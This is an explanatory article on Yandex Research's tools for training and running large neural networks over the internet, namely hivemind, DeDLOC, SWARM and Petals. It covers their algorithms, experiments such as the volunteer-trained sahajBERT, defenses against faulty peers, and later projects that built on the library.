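# Yandex Research's work on efficient and distributed training of large models

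## Why Yandex researchers turned to volunteer computers, and the hivemind library

Yandex Research is the artificial intelligence research team of Yandex, a Russian technology company best known for its search engine. Yandex says the team studies fundamental questions and also contributes its results to the company's products. Since 2020, its members have worked with university and industry partners to write free software for training and running large neural networks on computers that are far apart, differ in power and may disconnect at any time. The first of these tools was hivemind, a general library for training over the internet. DeDLOC, a method for training one model on volunteers' computers, followed in 2021. SWARM and Petals, which split a single model across many computers, came later. Separate work on faster training inside data centers produced the YaFSDP library in 2024.

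Much of the early work came from Max Ryabinin, a researcher at Yandex and at HSE University in Moscow. He wrote the first paper with an independent co-author, Anton Gusev. Later papers added people from Hugging Face (a company that hosts a large public repository of AI models), the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology and the University of Toronto. The University of Washington was a partner in a 2021 public demonstration, described in Training Transformers Together's *Train vast neural networks together*. Students at the Yandex School of Data Analysis, the company's teaching program, helped with the first truly collaborative experiments, according to Hivemind's *Acknowledgements*. Ryabinin later turned the research into an HSE dissertation, *Методы и проблемы децентрализованного глубинного обучения* (2023), or "Methods and problems of decentralized deep learning". Nasdaq suspended trading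 in Yandex's Dutch parent in February 2022. The parent sold the last of its Russian business to a Russian consortium in July 2024, according to The Moscow Times' *Yandex Parent Company Fully Divests from Russia* (2024), and now trades as Nebius Group.

### Who could afford to train a model

AlexNet, the network that first beat older methods in the ImageNet image-recognition contest, took five or six days to train on two gaming GPUs (graphics processors, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in deep learning). *Training Transformers Together* compares this with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which would have taken decades to train on a top server with eight data-center GPUs. In *Towards Crowdsourced Training of Large Neural Networks using Decentralized Mixture-of-Experts*, Ryabinin and Gusev (2020) cited estimates of $4.6 million to $12 million for a single GPT-3 training run and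 put the cost of the cluster used for it at more than $250 million. They feared that soon only laboratories with massive budgets could do competitive research.

A year later, the group's *Distributed Deep Learning In Open Collaborations* (Diskin, Bukhtiyarov and colleagues, 2021) added that the models anyone can download from public repositories reflect the interests of whoever paid to train them. Up-to-date language models existed for only a handful of languages, and image models rarely suited drawings, satellite pictures or microscopy. Researchers in those fields ended up working on problems for which a model already existed.

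As a remedy, Ryabinin and Gusev proposed borrowing computers from the public. They estimated that 10,000 desktop PCs at about $2,500 each have 8 to 15 times the combined throughput of a server pod with 512 V100s, then a standard data-center GPU. The estimate covers only arithmetic and leaves out the network between the machines, which is the main difficulty.

Other sciences had already used volunteer computing on a large scale. Diskin and colleagues cite figures for Folding@home, which simulates how proteins move: more than 700,000 volunteers contributed 2.43 exaFLOPs (billions of billions of arithmetic operations per second) to COVID-19 research in April 2020. BOINC, a platform that hosts many scientific projects, drew 41.5 petaFLOPs, about a sixtieth as much, from over 790,000 active computers in March 2020. A Folding@home volunteer receives a piece of simulation, works on it alone and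 sends back the result, but the parts of a neural network depend on one another throughout training.

### One model on many machines

Training repeats one step many thousands of times. The computer runs a batch of examples through the network, computes the gradient (the direction each parameter should change to reduce the error) and shifts the parameters slightly in that direction.

The usual way to spread training over several machines is data parallelism, in which every machine holds a full copy of the model and computes a gradient on its own share of the batch. The machines then have to combine their gradients, or their copies of the model would diverge. One arrangement uses a parameter server, a central machine that collects the gradients, updates the parameters and sends them back. Training can continue if a worker is lost, but every worker's full gradient must pass through the server's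 connection, so beyond some number of workers the server becomes the bottleneck.

All-Reduce averages gradients without a central server. *Moshpit SGD* (Ryabinin, Gorbunov et al., 2021) describes the simplest version. With four machines, each would split its gradient into four pieces. The first machine collects the first piece from every machine, averages them and sends the average back; the second does the same with the second pieces, and so on. Every machine ends up with the complete average, and the traffic per machine hardly grows as the group gets larger.

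Pipeline parallelism divides the model instead of the data, so the model can be larger than any one machine's memory. Each machine holds some consecutive layers, called a stage, and passes its activations (the intermediate values a layer outputs) to the machine with the next stage. Gradients travel back along the same chain. Splitting a batch into small portions keeps several stages busy at once.

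All of these methods were developed in data centers with fast, steady links. For a volunteer project, Ryabinin and Gusev assumed between a thousand and a million PCs, each on a 100-megabit home connection with delays of 20 to 250 milliseconds. They expected 5–20% of the machines to fail at least once a day, which for a thousand machines is a failure at least every half hour on average.

Data parallelism works poorly on volunteer computers. A volunteer's GPU, with 2 to 12 gigabytes of memory, may not hold the model at all. If it does, the gradient is as large as the model. For a billion 32-bit parameters, that is four gigabytes, which takes more than five minutes to send once over a 100-megabit line. With All-Reduce, one failed or slow worker also holds up all the others. A parameter server can let workers submit gradients whenever they are ready, so fast machines don't wait for slow ones,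 but by the time it applies a late gradient, other updates have changed the parameters from which the worker computed it. This gradient delay, or staleness, can slow or spoil learning. In a pipeline, the network delays every batch at each hop, and training stops when one machine switches off.

### Experts on different computers

Ryabinin and Gusev changed the network itself rather than the way it was divided. They used a mixture of experts, an idea then almost thirty years old. A mixture-of-experts layer contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and a gating function that picks a few of them for each input. If the experts are on different volunteers' computers, an input has to travel only to the few machines that hold the chosen experts. They named this distributed layer the Decentralized Mixture-of-Experts and the system around it Learning@home.

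With up to millions of experts, a gating function that scored each one separately would itself be too heavy. So each expert gets a position in a grid, written as a tuple of coordinates (u₀, u₁, …), and the gating function scores the coordinates. The priority of expert *f* for input *x* is the sum

g(x, f) = g₀(x)[u₀] + g₁(x)[u₁] + …

where each gᵢ is a small linear layer that produces one score for every possible value of coordinate *i*. A grid of 1,000 by 1,000 has room for a million experts, and the gating function has to produce only 2,000 numbers. Empty places in the grid leave room for new volunteers.

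Participants also have to find the chosen experts, and no single participant could keep an up-to-date list of machines that come and go. Learning@home uses a distributed hash table (DHT), a key-value store that the peers maintain together. BitTorrent file sharing uses the same kind of table. Every peer has a random identifier. To store a record, a peer hashes the record's key into a number of the same form and sends the record to the few peers whose identifiers are closest to that number. To retrieve the record, a peer repeats the calculation and searches for the same peers. In Kademlia, the variant that Ryabinin and Gusev used, each peer holds the addresses of only a small part of the network, and each request leads to peers closer to the target. The number of requests grows with the logarithm of the network's size, so a search among a million peers takes roughly twenty requests.

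The table stores the address of each expert's host. For each prefix of an expert's coordinates, it also lists the values that can come next. If three experts are named ffn.2.1, ffn.2.2 and ffn.2.6, the entry for "ffn.2.*" lists 1, 2 and 6. A peer looking for four experts keeps the four highest-scoring first coordinates, looks up the live second coordinates under each, adds the scores and keeps the four highest-scoring pairs. The search is greedy, so it discards an expert with a low-scoring first coordinate early, even if its total score would have been high.

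The peer then sends its input to the chosen experts and takes a weighted average of their outputs. Each expert's weight is exp(g(x, f)) divided by the sum of that quantity over the chosen experts. If an expert fails to respond in time, the peer leaves it out and rescales the other weights. For example, if four experts have weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and the third does not respond, the other weights become 0.5, 0.375 and 0.125, and training continues. The effect resembles dropout, a standard technique that switches off random parts of a network during training so that it does not rely too heavily on any of them. Ryabinin and Gusev expected the experts to develop overlapping specialties as a result. If all the chosen experts fail, the peer looks for another set, according to the project's early home page for Hivemind. When a volunteer leaves for good, another can take over the expert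 from its last saved copy.

The system hides the delay of slow connections by having each peer work on many batches at once, up to hundreds, so that the GPU stays busy while waiting for responses. This brings back stale gradients, but the problem is milder because two inputs usually go to different experts, and updating one expert does not make another expert's gradient out of date.

Ryabinin and Gusev first tested whether this hides the delay well enough. They spread 224 identical blocks over four GPUs and added a random delay after each block. Learning@home kept nearly its full speed with delays approaching 200 milliseconds, while ordinary model-parallel training, in which the layers sit on different devices, slowed sharply. They repeated the test on three rented machines in the western United States, the eastern United States and western Europe, with an average network delay of about 92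 milliseconds. Learning@home processed 300.8 examples per second with simple feed-forward blocks, against 7.23 for model-parallel training. With Transformer blocks, which language models use, the figures were 0.68 and 0.01. The gaps are large partly because model-parallel training was never meant for slow links, as Ryabinin and Gusev concede, and 0.68 examples per second is still very slow.

Finding four experts took 317 milliseconds with 100 DHT nodes and 764 milliseconds with 10,000, so the search took only 2.4 times longer in a network 100 times larger. But a model needs one search for every mixture layer. With 10,000 nodes and sixteen layers, searching would take about twelve seconds per batch unless peers cached earlier results.

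The other experiments tested whether a model still learns under such conditions. On MNIST, a simple set of handwritten digits, a delay of one second per batch hurt the mixture models less than a conventional network, and the largest mixture suffered least. Ryabinin and Gusev then trained a small Transformer with 256 experts on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia text, with one-second delays and a 10% chance that any expert would not respond. The failures improved the result. They attributed this to the dropout effect, which keeps a model from memorizing a small dataset. If they are right, there is no reason to expect the same benefit on a large one. Reviewers for NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that published the paper, at first found the experiments limited but accepted it after Ryabinin and Gusev replied. Earlier projects had trained networks on volunteers' computers, but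 each network was small enough to fit on a single machine. Ryabinin and Gusev had tested Learning@home only with simulated delays and on rented cloud machines, and had not yet trained a large model with it.

Two practical problems also remained. The speed tests used 100 to 200 megabits per second, one to two times the full capacity of the home connection the researchers had assumed. They suggested reducing this by sending numbers at lower precision. The second problem was that a faulty or malicious volunteer could return nonsense that spreads through the network during the backward pass. Having many experts limits the damage, since a bad one affects only the inputs sent to it, but the researchers did not test a defense.

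### From prototype to library

Hivemind grew out of the Learning@home code as a library for the deep learning framework PyTorch. It is still maintained, and GitPedia's *Hivemind* lists a release from January 2026. Two of the four main features its developers name come directly from the 2020 paper: the mixture-of-experts layer, and forward and backward passes that succeed even when some peers do not respond.

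In Hivemind, the DHT became a tool in its own right, designed to handle many small, short-lived records. The prototype had also used it to store saved copies of the experts. Each record has an expiration time, and five peers store it by default. An expert's listing expires after five minutes unless its host renews it, so a computer that disconnects drops off the list automatically. A new computer needs the address of only one active peer to join, and one behind a strict firewall can take part as a client that only makes outgoing connections, according to the Hivemind tutorial.

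The main addition is a way to average parameters without a master node. It brings back data parallelism, with a full model on every peer, and makes All-Reduce less fragile by running it in small groups that change each round. Ryabinin and colleagues illustrate the method, Moshpit All-Reduce, with nine peers arranged in a three-by-three square. The peers average within each row and then within each column, and after these two rounds all nine hold the exact overall average. Peers find their groups through the DHT, and two peers that have just shared a group must join different ones in the next round. If a peer fails, it disrupts only its current group.

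Because peers come and go, the square is never perfect, so the paper also analyzes random groups. If *N* peers split into *r* groups, each round multiplies the expected squared distance from the true average by (r − 1)/N + r/N². This factor is about one half for random pairs, however many peers there are, and about one sixteenth for groups of 16, a size the developers suggest in the documentation. In tests, the method trained an image classifier 1.3 times faster than competing decentralized methods, and the language model ALBERT-large 1.5 times faster on preemptible instances (cheap cloud machines that the provider can reclaim at any time).

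Hivemind's averaging code can drop a peer that stops sending data and continue with the others. It also accepts helpers that contribute no gradients and only assist with the averaging, so a computer without a GPU can still be useful. In Hivemind's *Quick Start*, the one essential change to an ordinary PyTorch training script is to wrap the usual optimizer (the routine that updates the parameters) in hivemind's own, which handles most of this for the user. The peers in that script train locally and average their parameters whenever they have together processed 10,000 examples. A peer that joins late first downloads the current state from another peer.

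The two halves of the library suit different models. The mixture-of-experts layer allows a network too large to fit in any one participant's memory, but only if the researcher designs the network around it. Averaging works with existing architectures if the whole model fits on each peer that trains it. The group used averaging in 2021, when volunteers trained sahajBERT, a language model for Bengali.

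## DeDLOC: training one model on volunteers' computers

The volunteers who trained sahajBERT used DeDLOC (Distributed Deep Learning in Open Collaborations), which Diskin and colleagues built on top of hivemind. Every peer that trains holds a full copy of the model, as in ordinary data parallelism, but nobody controls which peers join. Transformers in particular can learn badly if the batch size strays from the recommended value or the gradients are stale. If the batch size changed with the number of volunteers, two runs of the same experiment could produce very different models.

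DeDLOC therefore fixes the batch size and lets the time per step vary. Each peer computes gradients at its own pace, adds them up locally and reports to the DHT how many examples it has processed. A gaming PC might contribute 50 examples to a batch while a server contributes 500. When the total reaches the target, the peers average their gradients and all take the same step. A peer whose step count is behind the others' catches up as a newcomer would. The batches are large (4,096 examples for sahajBERT), so the peers communicate only occasionally. At least one reliable peer has to stay online to admit newcomers, but it can be a cheap server without a GPU.

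### Dividing the work

Some volunteers have a fast GPU and a slow connection, and others the reverse. DeDLOC assigns each peer to compute gradients, to aggregate part of everyone's gradients, or to do both. It looks for the assignment with the most training steps per second, which is

min( Σᵢ sᵢcᵢ / B , minᵢ Σⱼ gⱼᵢ / P )

Here sᵢ is the number of examples peer *i* can process per second, and cᵢ is 1 if that peer computes gradients and 0 otherwise. B is the batch size, P is the number of parameters, and gⱼᵢ is the rate at which peer *j* returns averaged values to peer *i*. The left-hand term is how often the peers can fill a batch, the right-hand term is how often the worst-connected peer can receive a complete averaged gradient, and the lower of the two limits the training speed.

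Suppose ten peers each process 40 examples per second and the batch size is 4,000, so they fill a batch in 10 seconds. If averaging takes 15 seconds, the group can take a step only every 15 seconds, and the GPUs are idle a third of the time. If two of the peers stop computing and spend all their bandwidth on aggregation, the other eight need 12.5 seconds to fill a batch. If this cuts averaging to 12 seconds, the group takes a step every 12.5 seconds instead of every 15.

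The search must stay within each peer's upload and download limits and the speed of the link between each pair of peers. An aggregator also cannot return averages faster than its slowest sender delivers gradients. Restricting every cᵢ to either 0 or 1 would generally make this a hard combinatorial problem, so Diskin and colleagues let cᵢ take any value from 0 to 1. This turns the search into a linear program, which computers can solve quickly. In their experiments, peers solved it about twice a minute, in less than 50 milliseconds each time. Every peer uses the same deterministic solver on the same program, so they all reach the same plan without a coordinator. A peer whose cᵢ is below 1 discards its own gradients and only helps with the averaging.

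### The one-round delay

The formula takes the slower of two times, not their sum, because DeDLOC uses delayed parameter updates. While the network averages the gradients of one batch, the GPUs already work on the next. In the first version of the example, a step takes 15 seconds instead of 25. The cost is exactly one round of staleness. If x is the vector of parameters, γ the learning rate and g the gradient, ordinary training computes

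xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − γ g(xₖ)

and the delayed version computes

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − γ g(xₖ₋₁).

Diskin and colleagues describe DeDLOC as mathematically equivalent to large-batch training on a regular cluster. Strictly, this holds only if the peers wait for each averaging round to finish, which the method allows but does not require. If they don't wait, they compute gradients from the previous round's parameters, which the proof does not cover. The proof addresses small variations in batch size, which occur because messages take time and peers often process a few more examples than the target. A larger batch only makes the gradient less noisy, so the standard convergence guarantees still apply.

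The support for the delayed version is empirical. Earlier work had found that delayed updates can shorten training for Transformers, and sahajBERT's error fell almost exactly as much per step as in a conventional run. Longer delays are harder to tolerate, and a 2026 Yandex study examines them.

### Averaging in alternating groups

A single failure can spoil an average over all peers. If each of 64 peers has a 1% chance of failing during a round, all 64 succeed only about 53% of the time. In experiments with several hundred active volunteers, most steps had at least one participant with network trouble. DeDLOC can therefore switch to Moshpit All-Reduce, a hivemind method that averages within small groups that change each round. With the same 1% chance of failure, all eight peers in a group of eight succeed about 92% of the time.

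With groups of eight, 64 peers reach the exact average in two rounds, as do nine peers with groups of three. Each peer's second group depends on which numbered piece of the gradient it averaged in the first round. All peers that averaged piece 3, for example, form one group, so each new group contains one peer from every old group. Ryabinin and colleagues show that Mᵈ peers in groups of M need *d* rounds if nothing fails. If peers do fail, the remaining copies still converge to the average over further rounds.

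Extra rounds take time, so DeDLOC chooses the group size with the fewest expected rounds, including restarts. In all the experiments that Diskin and colleagues report, the best choice was a single group of all peers, because there were few peers and serious failures were rare. These experiments therefore did not test the alternating groups.

### Tests on mixed hardware

The first controlled test trained ResNet-50, an image network, on eight servers with fast connections, on sixteen workstations with slow ones, and on all 24 machines together. The combined fleet learned fastest, beating the servers alone by 40% and the workstations alone by 52%. The researchers also timed the averaging step by itself:

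| Peers | All-Reduce | Parameter server | DeDLOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 at 1 Gb/s | 1.19 | 4.73 | 1.20 |
| 16 at 0.2 Gb/s | 5.3 | 39.6 | 5.3 |
| All 24 | 5.69 | 14.1 | 2.96 |
| 16 at 0.2 Gb/s and one at 2.5 Gb/s | 5.3 | 3.22 | 3.18 |

Diskin and colleagues give no unit for these times, but they are almost certainly seconds, because ResNet-50's gradient is about 100 megabytes and takes four seconds to send once at 0.2 gigabits per second. With identical peers, DeDLOC does no better than All-Reduce, and with one very fast peer, it does about as well as a parameter server. It clearly beats both only on the mixed fleet, where it is 1.9 times as fast as All-Reduce.

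The second test trained ALBERT-large, a compact language model, on sixteen cloud GPUs. Cutting their connections from 25 gigabits per second to between 50 and 200 megabits per second made training about 2.5 times slower. Using a linear program to divide the work then sped training up by about 47%, and adding four helpers without GPUs raised the gain to over 60%. With eight more GPUs that alternated between eight hours on and eight hours off, training reached 74% of the high-bandwidth speed. That last figure slightly overstates the method's benefit, because the group then had an average of 20 GPUs at work instead of 16.

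### sahajBERT

For the trial with real volunteers, the researchers chose Bengali, which has more than 230 million native speakers but had few language models. They recruited 30 Bengali-speaking volunteers and 10 others, who together contributed 91 devices. Usually 15 to 35 devices were active at once, and the median device contributed about a day and a half of GPU time. Training on Wikipedia and web text took eight days. A conventional run on eight V100 GPUs took 1.8 times as long.

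Diskin and colleagues compared sahajBERT with XLM-R Large, a model for 100 languages trained on 500 data-center GPUs. sahajBERT scored lower at recognizing names in text (95.45 against 96.48) but higher at sorting news articles by topic (91.97 against 90.05). On both tasks, it beat two smaller models that cover Bengali. Fourteen volunteers later trained a version four times larger in 22 days, which scored 96.59 on names and 92.91 on news topics. Its lead over XLM-R on names is within the margin of error.

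These are good results for a model with 17 million parameters, compared with XLM-R's 560 million. The small size also made the project feasible. ALBERT reuses the same weights in every layer, so training it takes a lot of computation for each parameter that peers exchange. At 32 bits per parameter, sahajBERT's gradient takes between five and six seconds to send over a 100-megabit line, while XLM-R's would take three minutes.

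The organizers also supplied sixteen preemptible T4 GPUs. In their cost analysis, sixteen T4s train about as fast as eight V100s, so these machines alone could have roughly matched the baseline if they had stayed available. In that case, the volunteers would account for a little under half of the total speed. Many volunteers used free cloud GPUs rather than home computers. The message that opened the run directed them to Google's Colab and Kaggle services and promised an option for local machines later.

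Volunteers save the organizers money. Diskin and colleagues estimated that renting eight V100s would cost $16,898 a month and renting sixteen preemptible T4s would cost $2,074. If volunteers supplied all the GPUs, the organizers would pay $257 for four small servers, and each volunteer would pay $9 to $30 a month for electricity and internet access.

The group's next public run, described in *Training Transformers Together* (Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues, 2022), was less successful. It trained an image generator similar to OpenAI's DALL-E and completed about 80% of the planned training in two and a half months, with 37 outside volunteers who each contributed at least ten minutes. The model drew some prompts realistically, but for others it got the colors and textures right and the shapes wrong. The researchers blamed the model's small size.

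### Malicious participants

A single peer can push the averaged gradient anywhere by sending a large enough false gradient. DeDLOC guarded against this with an allowlist. Moderators approved each volunteer's Hugging Face username, and a server then issued a temporary signed pass that the volunteer's computer attached to every message. The pass keeps strangers out and prevents impersonation, but an approved participant can still send false gradients, deliberately or because of a faulty GPU.

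In *Secure Distributed Training at Scale*, Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues (2021) developed a defense that does not require trusting any particular peer. It clips gradients that are far from the others, so they can shift the average only by a limited amount in any one step. Small attacks repeated over many steps could still add up, so after each step a shared random draw picks some peers to check others. Each peer has already published a hash (a short fingerprint) of its gradient and works on a batch that anyone can reconstruct, so a checker can repeat the calculation and compare the result with the hash. If the checker reports a mismatch, all the peers repeat the calculation and ban either the checker or the peer it checked, whichever was wrong. Attackers cannot predict the draw, so the more often they cheat, the sooner they are likely to be caught.

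The proof covers attackers who collude and know almost everything about the honest peers, provided they make up less than half of the group. Training still converges under these conditions, and reaching a high enough accuracy takes about as many steps as it would without attackers. All peers must have access to the same training data, which rules out projects with private data. The proof concerns how peers process the data, so it doesn't cover harmful examples in the dataset itself.

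The researchers tested an image classifier with sixteen peers, seven of them malicious. When two peers did the checking in each step, using an eighth of the computing power, the classifier recovered its accuracy after every attack. The peers usually banned all the attackers within 150 steps. ALBERT-large also recovered from the attacks tested on it, although some sharply raised its error for a while.

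In an open project, one attacker can also join under many names and become the majority. Gorbunov and colleagues suggest making newcomers compute correct gradients for some time before their work counts, so that influence depends on computing power rather than the number of accounts. They present this as a heuristic, without a proof.

### Who built on hivemind

Prime Intellect, a company that trains models across scattered data centers, used hivemind in 2024 to reproduce DiLoCo, a training method that needs very little communication. Each worker trains alone for hundreds of steps, then the workers average the total change in their parameters and apply it as if it were one gradient. In *OpenDiLoCo*, Jaghouar, Ong and Hagemann (2024) trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model this way across Canada, Finland and two US states. The workers trained for about 67 minutes at a time, then spent five minutes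 averaging.

Hivemind can connect machines behind the network address translation that most routers use, which the usual communication library for GPUs cannot do. However, hivemind did not work with sharded data parallelism, so each GPU had to hold the whole model.

Prime Intellect soon stopped using hivemind. It no longer maintains OpenDiLoCo and refers users to its successor, according to SourcePulse's *OpenDiloco by PrimeIntellect-ai*. The company trained its ten-billion-parameter INTELLECT-1, whose technical report Ryabinin co-wrote, using Meta's Gloo library over a virtual private network, which slowed training. It then wrote its own library so that machines could join or fail at any moment. Prime Intellect's *PCCL* (2025) explains the problems with Gloo and similar libraries but gives no reason for leaving hivemind.

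Pluralis, another company in the field, trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model in 2025 on more than 1,700 consumer-grade GPUs, splitting the model across peers as SWARM does. Snewin writes in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack* that the company could not have built its software without hivemind but outgrew much of the library. Moshpit averaging was too slow because it needed several rounds. It also worked best with 50 to 100 peers, far more than were usually available for one part of the model, and groups often failed to form. Pluralis replaced it with a single All-Reduce round that continues with whichever peers remain. It also split the DHT, which had become a bottleneck, into several smaller ones.

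Pluralis' *What is Agora?* lists two larger runs in 2026, with about 8 and 13 billion parameters. The first processed 532 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 37 billion in 2025. Gensyn's *RL Swarm* also uses hivemind, but to carry messages between separate language models that practice reasoning and criticize one another's answers.

### How far internet training has come

Covenant-72B, from March 2026, has 72 billion parameters, more than 4,000 times as many as sahajBERT. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained it on 1.1 trillion tokens over ordinary internet connections, and anyone with suitable hardware could join without approval. Their method is related to DiLoCo. After training alone for 30 steps, each peer sends only the largest 64 of every 4,096 changes, rounded to two bits each, and keeps the remainder for later rounds. This makes the messages more than 146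 times smaller. In each round, peers computed for 20 minutes and communicated for 70 seconds, so they spent about 94.5% of the time on training, compared with 82% for INTELLECT-1, a much smaller model.

On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Covenant-72B scored 67.1. Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, a 2023 model trained in a data center on almost twice as much text, scored 65.6. LLaMA-2 did better on several other tests, including HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning (84.3 against 80.6). Training over the internet can thus produce a model about as good as a data-center model of similar size from three years earlier.

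Each peer in this project needed at least eight B200s, which are expensive data-center GPUs, rather than a home computer. On average only 17 peers contributed to a step, though at least 70 took part over the whole run. The project was less decentralized than DeDLOC in one respect, in that peers exchanged their updates through Cloudflare's storage service and a validator chose which ones to include by testing whether they improved the model. Participants earned rewards through a blockchain, whereas sahajBERT's volunteers got a place on a leaderboard.

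Runs of this size are still below some regulatory thresholds for computing power. Training Covenant-72B took about 5 × 10²³ operations, by the usual estimate of six per parameter per token. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, about twenty times as many. Spreading a run over many sites could make its total harder for a regulator to check, though it does not reduce that total.

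## SWARM and Petals: splitting one model across machines on the internet

DeDLOC requires every peer that trains to hold the whole model, which rules out models with billions of parameters on most volunteers' GPUs. Sharded data parallelism avoids this by having each device store a slice of the model and fetch the rest when needed. In *SWARM Parallelism*, Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues (2023) estimated that these transfers would add about five and a half minutes to every pass through a billion-parameter model over a 100-megabit connection. They chose pipeline parallelism instead, because its traffic depends on the size of the activations rather than the number of parameters.

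### Why larger models tolerate slower networks

Ryabinin and colleagues started from a simplified pipeline in which each stage multiplies an n-by-n matrix of activations by an n-by-n matrix of parameters and sends the result to the next stage. The multiplication takes about n³ operations, but the result contains only n² numbers. Doubling n therefore multiplies computation by eight and communication by four, so a stage computes twice as long per byte it sends. They called this the square-cube law, after the physical principle that an object's volume grows faster than its surface area.

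In this simplified version, the batch grows with the layers. In a Transformer with a fixed batch, doubling the width multiplies most of the computation by four and the communication by two, so the ratio of computation to communication still doubles.

To test the idea, the researchers placed twelve Transformer layers on twelve servers with one V100 GPU each and limited the connections to 500 megabits per second. The GPUs spent 18% of the time running the model when the layers were the size of those in BERT-base, a small language model from 2018, and 82% when they were the size of GPT-3's. GPT-3's layers are 16 times as wide, so each needs about 250 times as much computation but sends only 16 times as much data. Adding a round-trip delay of 100 milliseconds, roughly that between continents, lowered the two figures to 3% and 60%. These figures count all the time a GPU spent running the model,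 however efficiently it ran.

Compression helps smaller models in the same way. SWARM rounds activations and their gradients from 16 bits to 8 before sending them, which halves the traffic. In a test on Wikipedia text, this barely changed the final perplexity (a measure of prediction error), which was 21.13 with compression and 21.02 without. Shrinking the activations to a quarter of their size raised perplexity more. With four stages, passing them through a narrow extra layer raised it from 19.7 to 28.9, while keeping only the largest of every four values raised it to 21.3.

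### Randomized pipelines

An ordinary pipeline runs at the speed of its slowest machine and stops when any machine fails. SWARM assigns several peers to each stage, all with the same layers and parameters. A program called a trainer finds the peers through the DHT and builds a new route for each small portion of the batch by picking one peer at every stage.

The trainer keeps a running total for each peer and adds that peer's average response time to it whenever it sends the peer a portion of work. The next portion goes to the peer with the lowest total. If peer A takes one second per portion and peer B takes two, A gets twice as many portions. Response times include the network delay, so the trainer also favors nearby peers. If a peer doesn't respond, the trainer sends the portion to another peer at the same stage and avoids the failed one until it announces itself again.

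As in DeDLOC, the batch size is fixed and delayed parameter updates are optional, but peers average gradients only with others at the same stage.

A stage that loses too many peers will still slow down the others. At regular intervals, the peers post the lengths of their work queues in the DHT, and the least busy peer from the least busy stage moves to the busiest stage, where it downloads the current parameters and optimizer state from the peers already there. Ryabinin and colleagues simulated this using 32 hours of data on how many cloud machines were available. Without rebalancing, throughput had dropped to 45% of the best possible level by the last hour. With a move every five minutes it was 89%, and with one every minute it was 92%. Training can continue as long as each stage has at least one working peer.

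### The run on 400 cheap GPUs

In the largest experiment, the group trained a language model for about four weeks on 400 preemptible T4s. Its learning curve closely resembled that of a conventional run on 128 A100s, which are much faster GPUs.

The model had only 1.01 billion parameters but needed as much computation as one with 13 billion. Each of its three stages had 16 layers that shared a single set of weights, as in ALBERT, so peers had fewer gradients to average. In a separate speed test, the 400 T4s processed 17.6 examples per second with weight sharing, 92% of the estimated speed with an infinitely fast network. Without weight sharing, they processed 8.8 per second, or 46%. The same change slowed 56 A100s from 16.9 examples per second to 8.0. SWARM can therefore run models of this size without weight sharing, but at about half the speed. The four-week run did not test whether it could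 train one to the end.

Training also required much more bandwidth than the 100-megabit home connections that Ryabinin and Gusev had assumed. To stay fully busy, a T4 at the middle stage had to send about 318 megabits per second and receive 398, not counting gradient averaging.

For some models, offloading is faster than SWARM. It keeps parameters or other training data in the computer's ordinary memory and moves them to the GPU when needed. The researchers compared the two methods on sixteen reliable V100s with 500-megabit links and about 100 milliseconds of added delay. With GPT-3-sized layers, SWARM processed a large batch in 187 minutes, compared with 218 for GPipe, a standard pipeline method, and 273 for offloading. With a shared-layer model like the one in the long run, offloading took 372 minutes and SWARM took 453. However, offloading GPT-3-sized layers required twice the 128 gigabytes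 of ordinary memory that each test machine had.

The economic case for SWARM depends on using cheap machines. Training ALBERT-large to a fixed error cost $1,374 on eight reliable V100s and $498 on 32 preemptible T4s. The T4s also finished sooner, in 141 hours rather than 175. Ryabinin and colleagues recommend standard methods for uniform clusters and for models with fewer than a billion parameters.

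### Petals: running a model that nobody can hold

Members of the same group also applied the idea to models that others had already trained. In 2022, BigScience, an open research collaboration, released BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters. Although anyone could download BLOOM, few could run it. *PETALS* (Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2022) presented a system that lets people run such a model together. BigScience's GitHub account hosts the code.

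At 16 bits per parameter, BLOOM takes up 352 gigabytes, so it would need 44 servers with 8-gigabyte GPUs. Petals stores almost all the weights in 8 bits, which cuts this to 22 servers. This also halves the number of network hops for every word and leaves fewer machines that can fail. Unusually large values, about 0.1% of the total, stay at 16 bits because rounding them would do the most damage. BLOOM's average score on three language tests was 70.3 with 8-bit weights and 70.1 with 16-bit weights. Generation on a single machine was about 5% slower with 8-bit weights.

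A Petals user runs a client, which stores only the tables that convert between tokens and vectors. These make up less than 3% of BLOOM's weights, so the client needs 12 gigabytes of ordinary memory and no GPU. Each server holds as many consecutive layers as fit on its GPU. A new server checks the DHT for the layers with the least capacity and loads those, and servers later switch layers if this would raise total throughput by at least 20%. In a simulation with 206 servers that joined and left in a daily cycle, throughput usually stayed within 10–15% of the best possible. When servers picked their layers at random, the model usually could not run because some layer had no server.

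The client then looks for the fastest chain of servers that covers all the layers. For each server, it adds the network delay to the computing time, which is the time per layer multiplied by the number of layers. Suppose a model has 20 layers. One server that is 20 milliseconds away and needs 5 milliseconds per layer would take 120 milliseconds to run them all. Two servers that are each 10 milliseconds away and run 10 layers each, at 4 milliseconds per layer, would take 100 milliseconds together, so the client would choose them.

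### Recovering from a failed server

A language model generates one token at a time, and each token has to pass through every layer before the next can start. For each new token, the layers need intermediate results, called attention keys and values, from all earlier tokens. Each Petals server caches these for its own layers, so the client only has to send the newest token's activations. For a model as wide as GPT-3, that is 24 kilobytes, which takes about two milliseconds to send at 100 megabits per second. For a single user, generation speed therefore depends more on the distance between servers than on their bandwidth.

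If a server disconnects, its cache is lost, so the client keeps a copy of all the inputs it has sent to each stage. When a server fails, the client finds a replacement and sends it the stored inputs, and the new server uses them to rebuild the missing keys and values in one pass. The other servers keep their caches.

Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues (2023), in *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet*, compared this with two simpler approaches. They ran a 7.1-billion-parameter version of BLOOM on four GPUs in one machine and simulated failures. These are the speeds in tokens per second for a text of 1,024 tokens:

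| Chance that a transfer fails | Restart after a failure | Keep no cache | Petals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5 | 0.89 | 10.7 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 11.8 | 0.89 | 10.7 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.48 | 0.89 | 7.76 |
| 1 in 100 | Over an hour | 0.89 | 2.17 |

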